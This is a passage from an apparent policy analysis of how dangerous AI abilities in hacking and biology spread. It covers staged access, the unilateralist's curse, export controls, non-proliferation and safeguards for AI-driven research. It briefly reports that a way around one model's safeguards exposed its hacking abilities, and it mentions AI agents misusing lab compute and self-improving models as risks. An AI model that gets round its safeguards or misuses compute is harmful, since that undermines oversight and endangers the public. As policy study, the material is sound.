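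Finding more flaws is useful only if it leads to fewer successful attacks, and the study can't yet show that. Of the 13 firms' flaws disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. The share exploited fell only because many more flaws were disclosed. The numbers are small, and although they rule out a doubling of attacks, they don't rule out a moderate change in either direction. Attackers had also probably prepared many of the post-launch attacks before the launch. The result is still reassuring on one point, because publishing so many extra flaws could have given attackers new ideas, and there is no sign that it did.

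The extra work also did not visibly slow repairs. Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent in fixing flaws that outside researchers reported, but they cover only flaws that the vendors fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk estimates about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months, far longer than the usual lag of open-weight models. This comparison is rough, because disclosures sped up over the summer and other organisations also had the model. But it suggests that a head start of a few months may be too short even for software.

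Mosk also warns that a fix protects only people who install it, which many are slow to do, and that defenders have been searching with a better model than attackers have. Once attackers get comparable models, the result will depend on the relative abilities of both sides. Flaws already fixed will stay fixed for people who have updated, but an attacker with a model as good as Mythos could go after flaws that remain unfixed.

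### Why biological defences take longer

A software company can copy a fix to a billion devices in a day at almost no cost. A vaccine has to go through human trials, then factories have to make it and health workers have to give it to each person. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was by far the fastest development of a new vaccine up to then, but about one and a half million people had already died by official counts.

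Vaccine makers also need to know what they are defending against. Glasswing worked because the firms could search their own code for the flaws that attackers would look for. Nobody can search the human immune system and repair its weak points in advance, and a list of the viruses that someone might build would itself be dangerous. Governments can avoid this difficulty with general precautions, such as stockpiling protective equipment, improving ventilation in buildings, and requiring companies that make DNA to check their orders. But these precautions take years of spending on a threat that may never appear.

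Attackers are slower in biology too, as the laboratory trial with beginners showed. A hacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a terrorist group would need months or years of practical work. That gives defenders more time, but probably not enough to close a gap of several years. So a six-month delay helps a good deal against hackers but not very much against a biological weapon. Labs and governments therefore have a stronger reason to keep the most dangerous biological abilities out of public models for as long as they can, even if this somewhat inconveniences legitimate researchers.

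### One release is enough

A leader's secrecy protects the public only until some other capable company releases its weights. Suppose ten companies reach a dangerous ability within a year of the leader, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of releasing its model. The chance that at least one does is 89 percent, or 49 percent with only three companies. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. When several parties can each take a step alone, the one most optimistic about it effectively decides for everyone.

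AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set itself for releasing the weights. Neither body could stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from releasing them, and that would have been true even if the assessment had found that the model could design dangerous viruses.

Withholding models may even create more followers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries the use of GPS in a crisis, so Europe and China built their own systems at great expense, even though most of Europe was allied with the United States. A government that fears losing access to American models has a similar reason to pay for an alternative. Open-weight models are the cheapest to adopt, and no foreign company can switch them off.

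A ban on using foreign open-weight models wouldn't stop criminals, because they would ignore it. In July, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the opposite case in Washington that week. The statement is right about defenders who can't get a closed model, as Hugging Face's experience in July showed. But its argument is much weaker in biology, because having the same model as an attacker doesn't give defenders a vaccine.

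The problem may be more manageable than the calculation above suggests, because only a handful of companies can release models near the frontier, and most of them are in the United States or China. The Chinese government could tell its companies to stop releasing them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think it might do so if somebody used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. An agreement between two governments is hard to reach, but easier than persuading every AI developer in the world.

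### Non-proliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI somewhat as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips, which could report their own location, from sale to disposal. Labs would protect their weights and research ideas well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. Companies would put several layers of safeguards on the models they sell and check the identity of researchers who need dangerous abilities for legitimate work.

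They also propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. This addresses the follower problem directly, in the field where defences take longest. But the agreement would bind only those who joined it, and a line based on ability is hard to draw. A model released just below the line might not stay there, because other people can train it further, as they did with Evo 2. A safe line would have to be well below expert level, which would rule out models that many biologists would find useful.

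Chip tracking has the weakness described earlier, that a group adapting a free model may need only a few chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose keeping secrets from the most powerful governments. They think that would take years and drive away foreign talent, because Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. That is a reasonable compromise for stopping terrorists, since governments have their own reasons not to share a stolen model. It would fail if a government passed the model on to groups it supports, or guarded it badly. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution" to misuse, and value it because it gives society time to become more resilient.

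### Export controls

The United States no longer has a general export control on model weights. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally have refused export licences except for a list of close allies, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule's stated purpose included keeping such models from people who might use them to make chemical or biological weapons, FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the old one, along with the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

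The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could slow Chinese developers that release strong models, and so delay what criminals can download. It would not stop a gang from renting 40 chips through a company in Europe. The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for a law giving it authority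 to regulate such rentals.

The government can still act against a particular model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos or Fable models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski say the reported trigger was a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July Fable became available abroad again with tighter safeguards.

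The order stopped people from misusing those models for almost three weeks. It also took the models away from companies in allied countries that were using them for defence, while attackers could carry on with open-weight models. The order was based on nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous, so it was not aimed at American criminals.

Export law has an even bigger gap for research methods. American export rules have long exempted unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, as well as basic research that scientists intend to publish. The 2025 rule on weights left out open-weight models for the same reason. A company could publish something it would need a licence to sell to a single foreign customer. The rules can't force a lab to keep its work secret, though they can support one that chooses to.

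Closing that gap would raise a constitutional problem. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that licensing requirements for publishing encryption code violated the right to free speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the encryption controls of that decade a failure because the knowledge spread anyway through papers and free software. A licence requirement for publishing AI methods would probably face the same legal challenge and fail to stop the methods from spreading.

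### Staged access

Staged access is the remedy with the most evidence behind it, and it requires the least from other companies and governments. A lab can start it on the day it has a new model.

The hardest part is choosing who gets access. Glasswing began with some of the world's largest technology companies, which have the staff to check thousands of reports and fix the flaws. Small hospitals and town councils have neither the staff nor the access. When Microsoft or Cisco fixes a product they use, they benefit only if they install the update. A lab could do more for them by giving access to the firms that manage computers for many small organisations.

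Excluding whole countries also leaves people elsewhere at risk. Mosk found that the flaws attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers and use to attack others. Many of those devices are in homes outside China. Anthropic has obvious reasons not to give a Chinese company a model that can break into American networks, but Anthropic could use the model to search for flaws in those products and report them to the makers.

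Widening the group also makes a leak more likely. If each of 160 organisations had a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one case in a year would be 55 percent. That risk is tolerable if the lab monitors how people use the model and can cut them off, but it is too high to justify sharing the model's weights this widely.

Early access has some benefit even for code that nobody with access is checking. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They seem to have moved to products where they didn't have to compete with Mythos, though Mosk notes that the fall in reports on the Glasswing firms' products may partly continue an earlier trend.

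### Minimum safeguards for automated AI research

Clymer and colleagues, a group from Western and Chinese institutions, recommend four safeguards that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They say labs should understand how their systems are trained and tested even when AI does most of the work, and be able to detect AI agents misusing the lab's computing power. Labs should also quickly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risk that AI-driven research creates, and protect critical software from theft by people or AI systems.

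Labs should have the last of these in place before AI agents can quickly improve themselves or other systems to a catastrophic level with little computing power and the help of only a few people with ordinary technical skills. Beyond that point, a thief would no longer need a research team, and a stolen model could become more dangerous after the theft. That would remove the main reason a lab's research methods are currently of little use to terrorists. Clymer and colleagues stress that this is speculative and may never happen.

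Nothing obliges a lab to follow these recommendations. Most of the safeguards need more than two years of preparation, and protection against the most capable attackers needs years of sustained work, so a lab that waits for clear signs of danger would start too late. Telling the government is much quicker, and defenders can start before the ability spreads if the government passes the warning on. But an intelligence agency that learns of a new way to break into computers may prefer to use it instead.

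A company could also follow all four recommendations and still publish its weights. Clymer and colleagues accept that wider access can strengthen defences and spread power more evenly, but they urge caution with self-improving models until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks. Each developer could rule out publication in the meantime by promising not to release such a model before then. Outsiders could easily see if a developer broke this promise, but by then it would be too late to take the model back.
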